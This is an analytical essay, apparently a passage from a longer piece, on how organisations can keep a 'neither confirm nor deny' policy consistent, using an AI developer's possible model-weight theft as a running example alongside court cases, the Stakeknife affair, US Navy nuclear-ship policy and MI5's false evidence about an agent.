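If a person decided at random whether to refuse to answer, regardless of the truth, a refusal would reveal nothing. But someone who won't lie and refused on a random 10% of days would have to confess on about 90% of robbery days. The FAQ's version therefore has the person refuse on every robbery day and on some innocent days.

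Repeated questions can reveal more. Suppose the person refuses to answer on 10% of days overall, which means on about 9% of innocent days, and makes a new decision each time someone asks. A detective asks three times about the same Tuesday. One refusal puts the chance of a robbery at 10%, a second raises it to 55%, and a third raises it to 93%, because an innocent person would probably have answered by then. To avoid this, the person has to decide once about each day and keep to that decision.

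The FAQ acknowledges that refusing at random also reveals roughly how much there is to hide. Someone who refuses on 2% of days has secrets on at most 2% of days, whereas always refusing reveals no such limit.

A company would find this policy difficult to carry out. In some financial quarters, the die roll would require it to let a false story stand while its share price fell, and the executives would be tempted to roll again. Outsiders can't see the roll, so they would have to trust that the company made it, and did so before knowing whether there was anything to hide.

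### Choosing the questions and the words

The strict rule, taken literally, covers almost everything, so the FAQ narrows it with a test that compares what someone would lose by revealing a bad truth with what they would gain by revealing a good one. A suspect asked by the police about a crime would lose a lot by truthfully answering "yes" and gain little by truthfully answering "no", so they refuse to answer. Someone who has won a $1 million lottery that excludes Canadians gives their address, even if they would rather keep it private, because a winner who lives elsewhere gains far more by answering than a Canadian loses.

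The author says that probabilities also matter, especially for rare events. If the chance of a theft is 5%, an honest answer will be a denial 19 times out of 20. A company that doesn't yet know which answer is true does better to refuse only if the harm from admitting a theft is more than 19 times the benefit of a believable denial. At 1%, the harm must be more than 99 times the benefit. By this test, a company should answer most questions about its security. For example, customers already know whether its website was down this morning, and admitting it does little harm. Refusing could well be justified for weight theft, particularly since listeners can't check a denial and so only partly believe it.

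The company's policy then has to cover every other question that would give the answer away. Suppose the company refuses to discuss weight theft but will say whether it has had "any security incident". If it has had none, saying so also reveals that no weights have been stolen. After a theft, it can no longer truthfully give that answer. The same problem arises if it will say whether it has called the police or made an insurance claim, or why it replaced its head of security.

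Adding a reassurance to a refusal to comment creates a problem when the reassurance stops being true. In IR Impact's *The rumor mill* (2001), an investor-relations officer explains that her company doesn't comment on litigation, but that she can still say things like "there are no dates set". Once a court sets a date, she has to leave that sentence out, and anyone who has heard it before will notice. An AI developer that adds "but we have no reason for concern" to its refusals has the same problem the first time something is stolen from it.

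For the same reason, the company should fix its wording in advance and use it every time. The FAQ's author sometimes says "that's classified" instead because it sounds cooler, which is harmless if they choose between the phrases on a whim. But when a company changes its wording, there is usually a reason. If the press office normally says "we don't discuss model security" and one day sends a paragraph obviously rewritten by a lawyer, reporters will wonder what the lawyer was worried about. Response times should also be consistent, so a reply that normally takes ten minutes should not take two days when the story is true.

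People will also ask about the policy itself, and the company can answer openly. It can say which subjects the policy covers and promise that it would refuse to discuss them even if nothing had happened. But some questions about the policy are really questions about the incident, such as "Would you be refusing today if last week had been quiet?" Yudkowsky faces a similar problem in *Meta-Honesty*, where he is willing to explain when he would lie but will not let people use the explanation to extract particular facts. He suggests declining questions that come too close to such facts, sometimes even when this seems silly, and proposes using a random number to decide when to seem evasive when there is nothing to hide.

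### Everyone who might be asked

A person who follows the rule has to control only what they say themselves, but a company has to control its chief executive in a television interview, its engineers at conferences and the sales staff who answer customers' questions about security. It also has to bind partners, such as a cloud provider that stores copies of the weights. Any of them can undermine the policy without knowing about a theft. If a salesperson truthfully tells a customer every year that the company has never lost any weights, and then stops saying so, the customer can work out when the theft happened.

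A theft also creates a problem with staff who don't know about it. If the company tells its sales team to stop reassuring customers, the team will learn that something is wrong, but if it doesn't, the team will keep giving assurances that the company knows are false. The company can avoid this dilemma only by giving the instruction before any incident, when it reveals nothing. Everyone who might be asked then needs the same sentence to say and someone to pass persistent callers to.

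Lapses are bound to happen, so the policy should cover how to handle them. The FAQ recommends admitting that one should have started refusing earlier and then declining to continue. A company can do the same if an executive blurts out a denial, but it should do so every time. If it retracts only false denials, a retraction reveals that there was an incident.

### The temptation to deny false rumours

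Most rumours about a company will be false, and refusing to deny them is the most damaging part of the policy. Investors, customers and employees all want to hear that the story is wrong, and the company can truthfully tell them so. Each denial seems beneficial on its own, but it makes the company's next refusal more revealing, and that harm comes later and is harder to see. Managers who decide case by case will therefore nearly always deny false rumours, so the company has to settle the matter beforehand.

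American companies have long faced this choice over mergers, which they want to keep secret while they negotiate. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company, Basic, that had denied merger talks three times while it was in contact with its eventual buyer. The court observed in a footnote that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to speak, and that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. It added that the suggestion that "no comment" amounts to admitting talks "may well hold true" if companies truthfully deny merger rumours when there are no talks and say "no comment" when there are.

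Basic's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the company issued its first denial, in October 1977, because of a rumour that it was in talks with another firm, Flintkote. Basic found that the rumour was unfounded and promptly said so. But shareholders who sold in the following months sued, arguing that the company's statements had denied merger negotiations altogether. A company that says "nobody stole our weights in March" runs a similar risk. Listeners may take it to mean that nobody has ever stolen them, or they may notice that the denial covers only March and ask about other months.

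Lawyers took the case as support for answering questions about merger talks with "no comment." The day after the decision, Wachtell Lipton's *No Comment* (1988), a note from the New York law firm to its clients, stressed the importance of that response. Hazen, in *Rumor Control and Disclosure of Merger Negotiations or Other Control-Related Transactions*, had already described full disclosure and "no comment" as the only safe choices. Paul Gonson, the solicitor of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the court seemed to be saying "you are always safe if you say 'no comment.'"

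He was talking about safety from lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Silence, and Truth, Is Golden* predicted that people would probably take even a "no comment" as confirmation that a merger was in the works. The two views are compatible, because a refusal may be lawful and still reveal the secret. The court's footnote explains when a refusal will do so.

Denials can also fail because people don't believe them. Justice White, who dissented in part, noted that Basic's shares kept reaching record highs during the fourteen months covered by the lawsuit, despite the company's three denials of merger talks. He suspected that many investors had not believed them. If so, the denials exposed Basic to legal liability without concealing much.

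Stock exchanges push companies to respond to rumours rather than stay silent. The NYSE, in the 2015 text of its manual for listed companies, tells them to deny or clarify false rumours promptly and to make a "frank and explicit announcement" if unusual trading suggests that real news has leaked. A company that followed both instructions would confirm every true rumour, either by announcing it or by failing to deny it. A listed AI developer that wants a strict policy of neither confirming nor denying incidents would need to reconcile it with rules like these before it had to use the policy.

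The policy must also cover false details in reports that are partly true. Suppose a newspaper reports that Chinese hackers stole a developer's newest model, when a disgruntled contractor took an older one. The developer may want to correct the claim about Chinese hackers, since it could cause a diplomatic row. But if it corrects only that, it implicitly confirms the rest. It has to leave the mistake uncorrected, just as it would have to if the whole story were invented.

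### Three years of the same question

Suppose a reporter asks an AI developer every quarter for three years whether anyone has ever stolen its model weights. The developer discovers a theft just before the seventh call. Observers think there is a 1% chance in any quarter that it will discover one, and for simplicity they assume it never misses a theft. The table shows how likely they think it is that a theft has happened under each of three policies. In the middle column, the developer tosses a coin each quarter to decide whether to answer "no" or decline to comment, as long as it knows of no theft. In this example, it answered "no" on the sixth call.

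| After call number | Answers "no" until there is a theft, then refuses | Refuses half the time until there is a theft, then always | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 5.9% |
| 7 | 100% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 9 | 100% | 12.5% | 8.6% |
| 12 | 100% | 57% | 11.4% |

The first developer reveals the theft immediately and dates it to within three months. The second does very well at first, but after a theft the developer can never again say "no", and six refusals in a row start to look odd. Tossing the coin once and sticking to the result would not help, because if it came up "answer", the developer would have to say "no" six times and would then be in the first developer's position.

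Randomised refusal works better if each question covers only the last three months. The second developer could then refuse on the seventh call and, if nothing else had gone wrong, resume answering some later calls. Suspicion about the seventh quarter would stay at 2%, provided the developer never answered a later question about that quarter. However, a persistent reporter would go back to asking whether the developer had ever had an incident.

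None of the third developer's twelve refusals reveals anything. Suspicion still rises slightly, because another three months have passed in which a theft could have happened, and the developer hasn't denied one. The drawback of the policy is that a developer that had suffered no theft would face the same 11.4% suspicion. An honest denial would have reduced it to zero in this simple example, where the developer notices every theft and people believe its denials.

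A developer that has been answering "no" can still switch to refusing to answer if it does so before it has an incident to hide. It might answer once more and announce that from January it will stop answering, whatever happens. Anyone who believes the last "no" will have no reason to be suspicious when January starts, and will expect the first refusal. The announcement is much less convincing if it comes a week after an unexplained outage. Several developers could adopt the policy on the same date so that none of them appears to have a special reason, though a company that had already discovered a theft would be especially keen to join.

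### When conduct gives the answer away

Even twelve identical refusals are of little use if the company's actions reveal the theft. After a theft, the company needs to lock out the intruders, find out how they got in and stop them coming back. Employees can see much of this work, and customers and competitors can see some of it.

Resetting everyone's passwords and access keys, for example, can suggest a theft even if the company says nothing. Suppose that 80% of developers that discover a theft do this within a week, and that 4% of other developers do it in any given week for some other reason. If observers put the chance of a theft at 5%, news of a mass reset raises it to 51%. Now suppose they also hear that the company has called in outside investigators, which is twelve times as common after a theft as otherwise. The chance would rise to 93% if the two signs were independent. The true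 figure would be lower, because a lesser break-in would often cause both, but it would still be far above 5%.

A sudden outage is more ambiguous, since it could be caused by a fault. The departure of a head of security can be equally ambiguous, because people change jobs for many reasons, but it will attract attention if it comes the month after a mass reset and there is no successor. Observers put such signs together, and if a company explains the innocent ones ("she left to spend a year sailing"), they will notice when it doesn't explain the next.

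A company would need to do routinely what it would otherwise do only after an incident. If it resets every credential on a fixed date each month, a reset reveals nothing, and if it keeps investigators on a permanent contract, it doesn't have to be seen hiring them. Unannounced drills can provide cover for emergency shutdowns, but, as with randomised refusals, keeping the chance that a shutdown is real at 10% takes nine drills for every real emergency. Few companies would take a paid service offline nine times to disguise one emergency. A company that has just found an intruder also can't safely wait three weeks for the next scheduled reset.

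Leaks are even harder to prevent, because everyone who knows about the incident has to stay quiet. If 50 people know of a theft and each has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks is about 40%. With 200 people it is 87%. An investigation can easily involve that many people once it includes engineers, lawyers, executives and outside specialists. Merger talks leak in a similar way. In the Basic case, the U.S. Supreme Court cited research that found substantial trading just before merger announcements to be the "rule, not the exception".

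After a leak, the company should give the same refusal it gave before, to avoid adding to the suspicion. It also has to be careful how it treats the person who talked, because suing an employee for revealing confidential information confirms that the information was real. If the company publicly rebukes an employee who invented a leak but ignores a true one, people can work out which stories to believe.

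Intruders may be the first to see signs that a company has detected them. If they still have access when the company resets its credentials, they will be locked out, perhaps hours before any reporter calls. When resets happen every month, intruders can't tell whether one is a response to them, but they will know they have been noticed if a reset comes in the middle of the night and targets the accounts they were using.

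## How consistently have governments applied the policy, and what do courts require?

Governments have refused to confirm or deny for decades, often when the person asking had a strong claim to an answer. In court, they argue that an agency must refuse even when the true answer would harm nobody, because otherwise people could infer from each refusal that the answer would do harm.

Following this rule can look silly when the government has publicised the programme itself. In September 2025, the British government issued a press release about a new dark web portal for recruiting spies. When an MP asked a year later how well it had worked, a minister replied that the government does not comment on intelligence matters, according to UK Parliament's *Intelligence Services* (2026). But if ministers praised the portal whenever it did well, their silence in any other year would suggest that it had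 done badly.

### Why agencies refuse harmless questions

The Metropolitan Police made this argument to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance in Britain. Mark Kennedy, an undercover officer, had deceived an activist named Kate Wilson into a relationship. The police admitted that this breached her right not to suffer inhuman or degrading treatment, but Wilson thought the breach was worse than they admitted. She also wanted to know whether the police gave undercover officers imaginary partners as an excuse to avoid real relationships, and whether "Ed" and "Vinny", two friends Kennedy had introduced to her, were also police officers.

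In the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Kate Wilson v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2021), the police would neither confirm nor deny that two men, Ed and Vinny, were officers. They argued that the policy had to be consistent "even where disclosure in a particular case would not appear to be damaging". The tribunal let them refuse, but said that it would have ordered an answer if justice had required one. After hearing the police in private, the judges were satisfied that the answer made no difference to Wilson's claim, because either the men were not officers, or they were and nothing suggested that they had passed on what they knew about the relationship.

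The tribunal's statement gave Wilson information that a company's either-or reply about itself would not, because independent judges had looked at the evidence and found that the answer would not affect her case.

The same argument succeeded in an American dispute over tax informants. Thomas and Beth Montgomery had used sham partnerships to report losses of over $1 billion. After settling with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2014, they requested any whistleblower forms it held to find out how it had learned of the scheme. The IRS refused to say whether it had any.

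Sentelle (2022) upheld that refusal for the D.C. Circuit in *Montgomery v. Internal Revenue Service*. If the IRS refused to answer only when it had whistleblower records, each refusal would confirm that the records existed. People might then identify the whistleblower, especially if few had known enough to report the scheme. If only four people knew, for example, someone seeking revenge would have four suspects.

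The trial judge had accepted that an answer would not endanger an informant in every case. According to the US Department of Justice's *Montgomery v. IRS*, he held that the IRS still had to refuse consistently to protect informants in the cases where an answer would endanger them. He then checked the refusal privately by requiring the IRS to show him either that it had assured an informant of confidentiality or that it had no such records. He announced only that the IRS had shown one of the two.

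The IRS still had to give a legal reason for each refusal. In 2019, the same judge rejected one of its Glomar responses because the IRS had not said which exemption applied, according to another note from the US Department of Justice.

The risks are greatest when the secret is a person's identity. *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (Sales and Stephens, 2025), a Supreme Court judgment, quotes the government's reasons for refusing to say whether someone is an agent, as set out in 2003 by Robert Carswell, then Northern Ireland's most senior judge. Confirming that someone is an agent puts that person in immediate danger. Denying it may endanger someone else who is under suspicion, and it makes any later refusal to answer look like a confirmation. If the government denied every such claim, nobody would believe its denials. Agents who feared exposure might also stop providing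 information.

Suppose an armed group suspects 20 of its members and knows that two of them are agents. Each suspect has a 10% chance of being one. If the government truthfully clears ten of them, the chance for each of the others rises to 20%. If it clears all 18 who are not agents, it has identified the two who are without mentioning them, and they may be killed. Grossman described the same unravelling for boxes of apples.

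The argument gives an agency a reason to treat similar questions alike, but it doesn't establish how many questions count as similar. In Wilson's case, the police wanted the policy to cover all undercover policing tactics. British courts have spent much of the past decade deciding how broad such claims can be.

### Blanket refusals in the British courts

In 2014, several women were suing the Metropolitan Police over relationships with men who turned out to be undercover officers. The police would neither confirm nor deny that any of the men had worked for them. In the High Court, Mr Justice Bean ruled that the police could not maintain this response for Jim Boyling and Bob Lambert, whose police work was already public, but could for two others whom no official had identified. A few weeks later, the police confirmed that Boyling and Lambert had been undercover officers.

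This exception does little damage to the policy. Anyone could have predicted from public information which men the police would have to confirm, so the refusals about the other two revealed nothing new. The ruling also ended a refusal that no longer kept anything secret and mainly made the women's case harder to prove.

Sir Christopher Pitchford, the judge then leading the public inquiry into undercover policing, went further in May 2016. The police wanted NCND to protect undercover officers more or less as a group, while the people those officers had spied on wanted openness. Pitchford decided to consider each officer separately and weigh the harm disclosure might do against the public's interest in knowing. He accepted that a consistent policy had value but did not treat that as decisive. The inquiry has since published the cover names of dozens of officers.

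Deciding case by case would normally undermine a policy of consistent refusal, because each name that stayed secret would suggest that the judge had found a danger. The inquiry limited this problem by giving officers code numbers, so the public could learn that it was protecting the officer with a particular number without learning who that officer was. An agency can't use this method when someone asks whether a named man was its agent.

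### The Thompson inquest

In April 1994, gunmen shot dead Liam Paul Thompson, aged 25, in a taxi in Belfast. They had come through a hole in a "peace line", one of the barriers that separate Catholic and Protestant neighbourhoods. Residents said they had told the police that day that men were interfering with the fence. Thompson's family suspected that the security forces had colluded with the killers. The inquest opened in 1995, but hearings did not begin until April 2023. A law passed later that year gave the coroner until 1 May 2024 to finish hearing evidence.

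One question was whether an informer had warned the security forces about the attack. The police had seven folders of relevant documents, and a minister claimed public interest immunity for all of them. This rule keeps evidence out of legal proceedings if disclosing it would harm the public interest more than it would help justice. The coroner, Louisa Fee, accepted the claim but proposed to release a gist, or short summary, of the seventh folder. The police objected to her first version, then suggested a second with some information removed. The Northern Ireland Secretary opposed both, arguing that either gist would confirm or deny an informer's involvement or reveal other secret methods.

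Two courts in Belfast upheld the coroner's decisions. In December 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously overruled them and blocked both gists.

Sales and Stephens divided the decision into two parts. The minister assesses how much disclosure would harm national security. A court must accept that assessment unless the minister had no evidence for it, ignored something relevant, or was irrational, which in English law means that no reasonable minister could have reached it. The court then decides for itself whether the harm outweighs the interests of justice. Until then, courts had followed a 2013 ruling that let a coroner reject the minister's view for "cogent or solid reasons", which Sales and Stephens found potentially misleading. They also held that higher courts must weigh the harm against the interests of justice themselves, rather than just check whether the coroner's view was reasonable.

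They found that the coroner had made six errors. She had given the minister's assessment "proper regard" when she should have accepted it. She had decided that the gists removed the danger, which left her nothing to weigh. When she did weigh the two sides as an alternative, she used a lower estimate of the harm than the minister's. She had not asked for the minister's views before deciding, partly because she had treated the police as the party claiming immunity. She had also overlooked the deadline, which the inquest could no longer meet.

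According to the two justices, the gists were so short and vague that the coroner could not have based any findings on them. Publishing them when the inquest could not finish would only have encouraged rumour. Even a small risk is enough to block a gist that offers almost no benefit, so making a summary vague enough to be safe may also leave it not worth releasing.

The judges also had reservations about the government's evidence. An MI5 officer had sworn a statement explaining why the second gist would harm national security, but he had not read the folder that the gist summarised, and his reasons were general and theoretical. Although the government won, Sales and Stephens warned that such evidence could become "purely formulaic", and the government accepted that it should have given more detail.

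Deb, Murray and Tan (2025), in *Legacy Issues*, object that the court left the coroner with little to do except approve the minister's decision. The law describes her as weighing the public interest, but she has to accept the minister's view of one of the interests being weighed. They also complain that the court never explained how such an abstract summary could endanger anyone. Two of the three sit on the board of CAJ, a human rights group whose lawyers represented Thompson's brother. CAJ fears that ministers could use the ruling to conceal state agents' involvement in killings.

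The complaint about the missing explanation is strong. A public explanation might have revealed what the folder contained, but the Supreme Court heard secret evidence and could have written a secret judgment, which it decided was unnecessary. The judges had a general reason for caution, because agents in other countries might see the disclosure and wonder how carefully Britain would protect them. But that argument applies to almost any disclosure about intelligence, so a court can't use it to decide which gists are safe.

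Two public bodies in the case also gave different answers about the same folder. The chief constable first said that a gist would breach the NCND policy, then that his revised version would not. Sales and Stephens held that public bodies should try to agree before going to court and that, if they cannot, the minister's assessment will normally prevail.

### Will Britain name Stakeknife?

The Thompson case delayed a decision about "Stakeknife", the most famous agent of the Northern Ireland conflict. He worked for the British army inside the Irish Republican Army (IRA), in the unit that hunted informers. Most people believe he was Freddie Scappaticci, who died in 2023. In 2003, Scappaticci asked a court to make the government deny that he was its agent, and the reasons Carswell gave for neither confirming nor denying come from that case.

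Operation Kenova, a long police investigation, linked Stakeknife to at least 14 murders and 15 abductions. It concluded that his work had probably led to more deaths than it prevented, but the government would not let it name him in its final report in December 2025. On the day of the Thompson judgment, the Northern Ireland Secretary, Hilary Benn (2025), told Parliament that the government needed time to consider what the ruling meant for the request to name Stakeknife.

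In February 2026, a cross-party committee of MPs urged the government to name Stakeknife, according to The Independent's *Westminster committee urges Government to formally name Stakeknife*. The MPs had received assurances that naming him would not endanger current agents or deter new ones. They also wanted ministers to review the use of NCND in all cases from the conflict. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach's naming of Stakeknife puts pressure on British government* (2026) reports that the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, then named Scappaticci as Stakeknife in the Irish parliament, two hours after Benn had again declined to do so in London.

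The British government postponed its decision. A spokesperson said that month, in The Independent's *Government's continuing refusal to name Stakeknife 'deeply insulting' to victims*, that it could not yet respond formally because of continuing lawsuits and the Thompson judgment. Irish Republican News, a partisan outlet, reported in July in *British govt to pay out over unidentified double agents* (2026) that the government would pay about £10 million to 19 families. The settlement did not establish who Stakeknife was.

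Refusing to confirm that Scappaticci was Stakeknife can no longer protect him now that he is dead, and few people doubt that he was. The remaining argument for refusing is that other agents may want to know that Britain will keep their secret even after they die. The families' solicitor, Kevin Winters, replies that naming one man would not force the government to name others. But he also says that nine of the killings in the settled cases involve other, unidentified agents. Those victims' relatives would ask about these agents next, and the government would have to explain why its reasons for naming Stakeknife did not apply.

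The government could adopt a narrow public rule, such as naming dead agents whom an official investigation has linked to murder. Later refusals would then reveal less than they would after an unexplained exception for one man. But a refusal about a dead IRA man implicated in murder would still suggest that he had not been an agent.

Ministers already make exceptions to the policy, such as when they lifted it for Brian Nelson, an army agent in a loyalist paramilitary group, as Deb and colleagues point out. The government also acknowledges that the 1989 murder of the solicitor Pat Finucane involved state collusion, although The Irish Times' *Some material 'cannot be made public' in Pat Finucane murder inquiry* (2026) reports that parts of the evidence will stay secret. ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) describes how MI5 also departed from the policy over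 a neo-Nazi informant about whom it later misled courts. Britain therefore refuses to confirm or deny very often and makes occasional exceptions, with ministers largely deciding when.

### What if officials have already talked?

American courts apply a more precise rule in such cases, under which an agency that has officially acknowledged a fact can't use a freedom of information exemption to keep it secret. The test comes from *Fitzgibbon v. CIA*, a 1990 decision in a historian's long effort to obtain CIA records. Sentelle explains that the requested information must match what the government previously released and be as specific, and that the earlier release must have been official and documented.

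The test for official acknowledgement is strict. In its 2007 decision on Glomar responses, the D.C. Circuit considered a request for CIA records about Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician whose assassination in 1948 set off riots in Bogotá. The agency's director had read Congress excerpts from some of its dispatches about him that year. The court held that the director had acknowledged those dispatches, but that the CIA could still refuse to say whether it had any other records. Press leaks, however convincing, do not count as acknowledgement because the government has not confirmed them.

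The Montgomerys tried twice to meet the test. They first pointed out that the IRS had told an earlier court that it had no informant. Sentelle replied that people can file whistleblower forms without becoming informants, so the earlier statement did not reveal whether any forms existed. They then produced a letter in which the IRS referred to "withheld material", which suggested that it had something to withhold. The official responsible said that he had used standard wording by mistake, and the court did not penalise the agency for it.

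The CIA had less success in *ACLU v. CIA*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2013. The American Civil Liberties Union had asked for records about the use of drones to kill suspected terrorists. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, arguing that even admitting an interest in drone strikes would reveal something secret. By the time of the appeal, however, President Obama had discussed the strikes in an online question session, and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had defended them in a speech. Leon Panetta, while CIA director, had praised their precision and called them "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda's leaders.

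None of them had said outright that the CIA had documents about drone strikes. But the court found it implausible that an intelligence agency would have no records about strikes its director had publicly assessed. It rejected the Glomar response and sent the case back.

The government had not admitted that the CIA itself operated the drones, and the judges did not need to decide whether it did. When the ACLU's case resumed, the CIA acknowledged that it had records, which probably surprised nobody. It would not say how many it had or describe most of them, and the courts let it withhold their contents.

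The officials had wanted to convince the public that the strikes were accurate and legal, which they could not do without discussing them. Similarly, an AI developer that refuses to discuss attempts to steal its weights may still want to tell customers about an attack it defeated. No American court would hold a private company to the Fitzgibbon test, but reporters could reasonably ask why it described that attack and would not discuss the next one.

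The strict American test is also less useful to a company than it looks. Judges can ignore leaks, forgive mistakes and treat an informant differently from a form, but an intruder who sees a letter mentioning "withheld material" has no reason to ignore it.

### Nuclear weapons aboard ships

From the late 1950s, US policy was to neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons on any Navy ship. Suppose 100 ships could carry nuclear weapons and 30 did. A Soviet commander who knew only those totals would have to treat each ship as 30% likely to be carrying them. If the Navy said that the other 70 had none, he would know which 30 to follow. The policy also spared allied governments a public argument each time a ship arrived in port.

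New Zealand would not accept the policy. David Lange's Labour Party won the 1984 election promising to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The United States then asked permission for a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan, which was not nuclear-powered but could carry nuclear weapons. New Zealand's government wanted to be sure that the ship would arrive without any, but the United States would neither confirm nor deny this. New Zealand refused the visit in February 1985.

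The Buchanan may well have had no nuclear weapons aboard. But if the Navy had said so, other countries could have demanded the same assurance, and refusing to give it for a particular ship would have implied that the ship was carrying them. New Zealand suggested sending a type of frigate known not to carry nuclear weapons, but Washington did not accept this either. Choosing ships to suit a host's nuclear policy would also have revealed whether they carried nuclear weapons.

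The United States cut back military exercises and intelligence sharing with New Zealand, and in 1986 suspended its security commitments to it under the ANZUS treaty. New Zealand put its ban into law in 1987. The law allows the prime minister to approve a warship's visit only if satisfied that the ship will not be carrying nuclear weapons. It does not require the visiting navy to confirm this, so the prime minister can rely on other evidence.

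Japan had a similar ban, but the United States could keep refusing to confirm or deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons because Japanese leaders chose not to press it. For decades, Japanese governments said that the United States would have to consult them before bringing in nuclear weapons, and that since it had not done so, there could be none aboard. In 2010, an official Japanese inquiry found that the two governments had had a tacit understanding that let them avoid the issue.

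The conflict with New Zealand eased only after the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships. President George H. W. Bush ordered the removal in 1991, and the Navy completed it the following year. The United States could then announce that its surface ships did not normally carry nuclear weapons, while still refusing to discuss any particular ship. In 2016, New Zealand's prime minister approved a visit by the destroyer USS Sampson, the first by an American warship in more than 30 years. He could satisfy himself that the ship carried no nuclear weapons without the United States confirming it.

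### What made consistency easier?

The Navy and the IRS applied the policy to narrow subjects. A sailor could tell at once whether a question was about nuclear weapons on a ship, and an IRS clerk could recognise a request for whistleblower forms, so neither had to judge whether a particular answer would be harmful. British police and intelligence agencies have applied it to a much wider range of subjects, including agents' names, undercover tactics and surveillance methods, sometimes decades after the events. This has brought them into conflict with more people, including bereaved families whose claims judges and ministers find hard to dismiss. When one family wins a concession, others can ask why they should not get one too.

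The number of people who can speak with authority matters more than the number who know the secret. Thousands of sailors knew what their ships carried, but they all had the same answer to give, and none of them could make official policy by saying something else. The CIA's neither-confirm-nor-deny response on drones failed because three very senior people wanted to explain themselves. In Northern Ireland, the chief constable and the minister could not agree on what the policy required.

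A legal right to refuse also helps, because it lets an agency stay silent even when someone has a good reason to ask. The IRS could cite an exemption written by Congress, and British ministers can claim public interest immunity. In exchange, they have to let a judge review the refusal. This makes the policy more credible to outsiders, who would otherwise have only the agency's word.

A private company can't call on a judge to reassure the public in this way. The New Zealand dispute also shows that a right to remain silent does not oblige anyone to do business with you. New Zealand was free to close its ports to the Navy's ships when the Navy refused to answer. A government department could require an AI developer to confirm in writing that nobody had stolen its model's weights before buying access to the model. The developer could refuse, but it might lose the contract even if nobody had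 stolen anything.

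## What happened when MI5 broke its own policy?

A judge can vouch for an agency's refusal to confirm or deny something only if the agency has told the judge the truth. For almost three years MI5, Britain's domestic security service, maintained in court that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a neo-Nazi accused of abusing two women was its agent. But one of its senior officers had told a BBC journalist that he was.

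### Nine phone calls

In June 2020, the journalist Daniel De Simone was preparing to expose a man now known as X as a dangerous extremist. MI5's head of communications, whom the courts call Officer 2, rang De Simone on 8 June. *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025), a High Court judgment, records nine calls between them, including two of at least 40 minutes. Officer 2 said that X was an agent and that he had authority to say so. He wanted De Simone to leave X out of a forthcoming broadcast, and De Simone agreed. Officer 2 also departed from the policy on five other people De Simone was investigating.

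A journalist has no reason to drop a story when MI5 refuses to comment, but has a strong one on learning that the story could expose an agent. But if MI5 regularly confirms agents in private to stop stories, a refusal to comment becomes evidence that the subject is not an agent. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 30% chance that his subject is an agent, and knows that MI5 privately confirms half of the true cases. If MI5 only refuses to comment, the chance falls to about 18%, which mildly encourages him to publish. He can also test any hunch by telling MI5 that he is about to print it.

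### What MI5 told the High Court

De Simone returned to the story in late 2021 with allegations that X had abused two partners and had used his MI5 work to terrorise one of them, known as Beth. In January 2022, the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, asked the High Court to stop the BBC from broadcasting the story. Witness A, a deputy director of MI5, said in a signed statement that during the 2020 discussions MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's role. According to Witness A, MI5 had only explained that parts of the story would damage national security and asked De Simone to remove them.

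Even on this account, MI5 had strongly hinted that the person was connected to it, unless it also made such requests about people who were not.

De Simone replied that the account did not match his recollection "in various respects". The BBC and its lawyers could not attend the closed parts of the case, so two security-cleared barristers, called special advocates, represented its interests there. The advocates asked MI5 for its notes of the calls. MI5 said it had none, and argued that this supported its account because officers would have recorded a departure from the policy. It added that the BBC had not claimed there had been one. De Simone could not correct this because he did not know that anyone was asking about the calls.

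The missing notes were poor evidence of whether MI5 had departed from its policy. If officers never took notes, there would be no note whether or not they had departed from it. Carr and colleagues point out that MI5 should have been less confident because it could not produce a note of any of the nine calls. MI5 also told the special advocates that it had no policy of noting all calls with journalists, but its written policy required staff to record every contact with the media. Officer 2 later said that he had "almost certainly" made notes but no longer had them.

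The special advocates sent eleven more questions. MI5 replied five days before the main hearing, again denying that it had departed from its policy, and the advocates could not pursue the matter further. The court barred the BBC from naming X but let it broadcast most of the story, including the claim that he was an agent.

### Three checks on one man's account

IPCO, the watchdog that inspects MI5's use of agents, came close to discovering the truth. According to its *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office* (2025), inspectors examined X's file in August 2022, found a record permitting Officer 2 to tell the BBC about X if he thought it necessary, and concluded that MI5 had done so.

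IPCO sent MI5 a draft report in February 2023, and MI5 objected. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, defended the finding that December and asked for any documents from the time that supported MI5's denial. MI5 had none, so it sent evidence it had prepared for the High Court. In March 2024, IPCO removed the finding from its final report but strengthened its criticism of MI5's record-keeping.

Meanwhile, Beth had brought a human rights claim against MI5 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. *Beth v Security Service* (Singh, 2025), the tribunal's later judgment on how MI5 had misled it, explains that a barrister assisting the tribunal saw the correspondence with IPCO and felt unable to question the watchdog's revised conclusion. MI5 also told the tribunal that the High Court had accepted Witness A's evidence.

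The High Court, IPCO and the tribunal had all relied on Officer 2's account, although they seemed to have tested MI5's claim separately. Suppose that each check would miss a false claim one time in five. Three independent checks would all miss it one time in 125, but if the second and third simply accepted the result of the first, all three would miss it one time in five.

At a hearing in May 2024, Beth's lawyers asked for an answer in private. MI5's barrister objected that this would break the agency's fundamental guarantee to agents that it "will never reveal your status to third parties". The tribunal ruled for MI5 that June, saying the principle relied on "the absolute consistency of its application". It reasoned that the guarantee would be worth less if MI5 had to decide case by case whether to keep it. It also found that MI5 had gone to "extensive lengths" to uphold the policy.

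### The recording

In November 2024, De Simone told MI5 that the BBC planned to report what Officer 2 had said. Government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by its entire account, and they invited him to provide evidence. On 13 December, members of MI5's legal team went to the BBC and listened to a recording of one of the calls. The following month, MI5 admitted that its evidence had been false.

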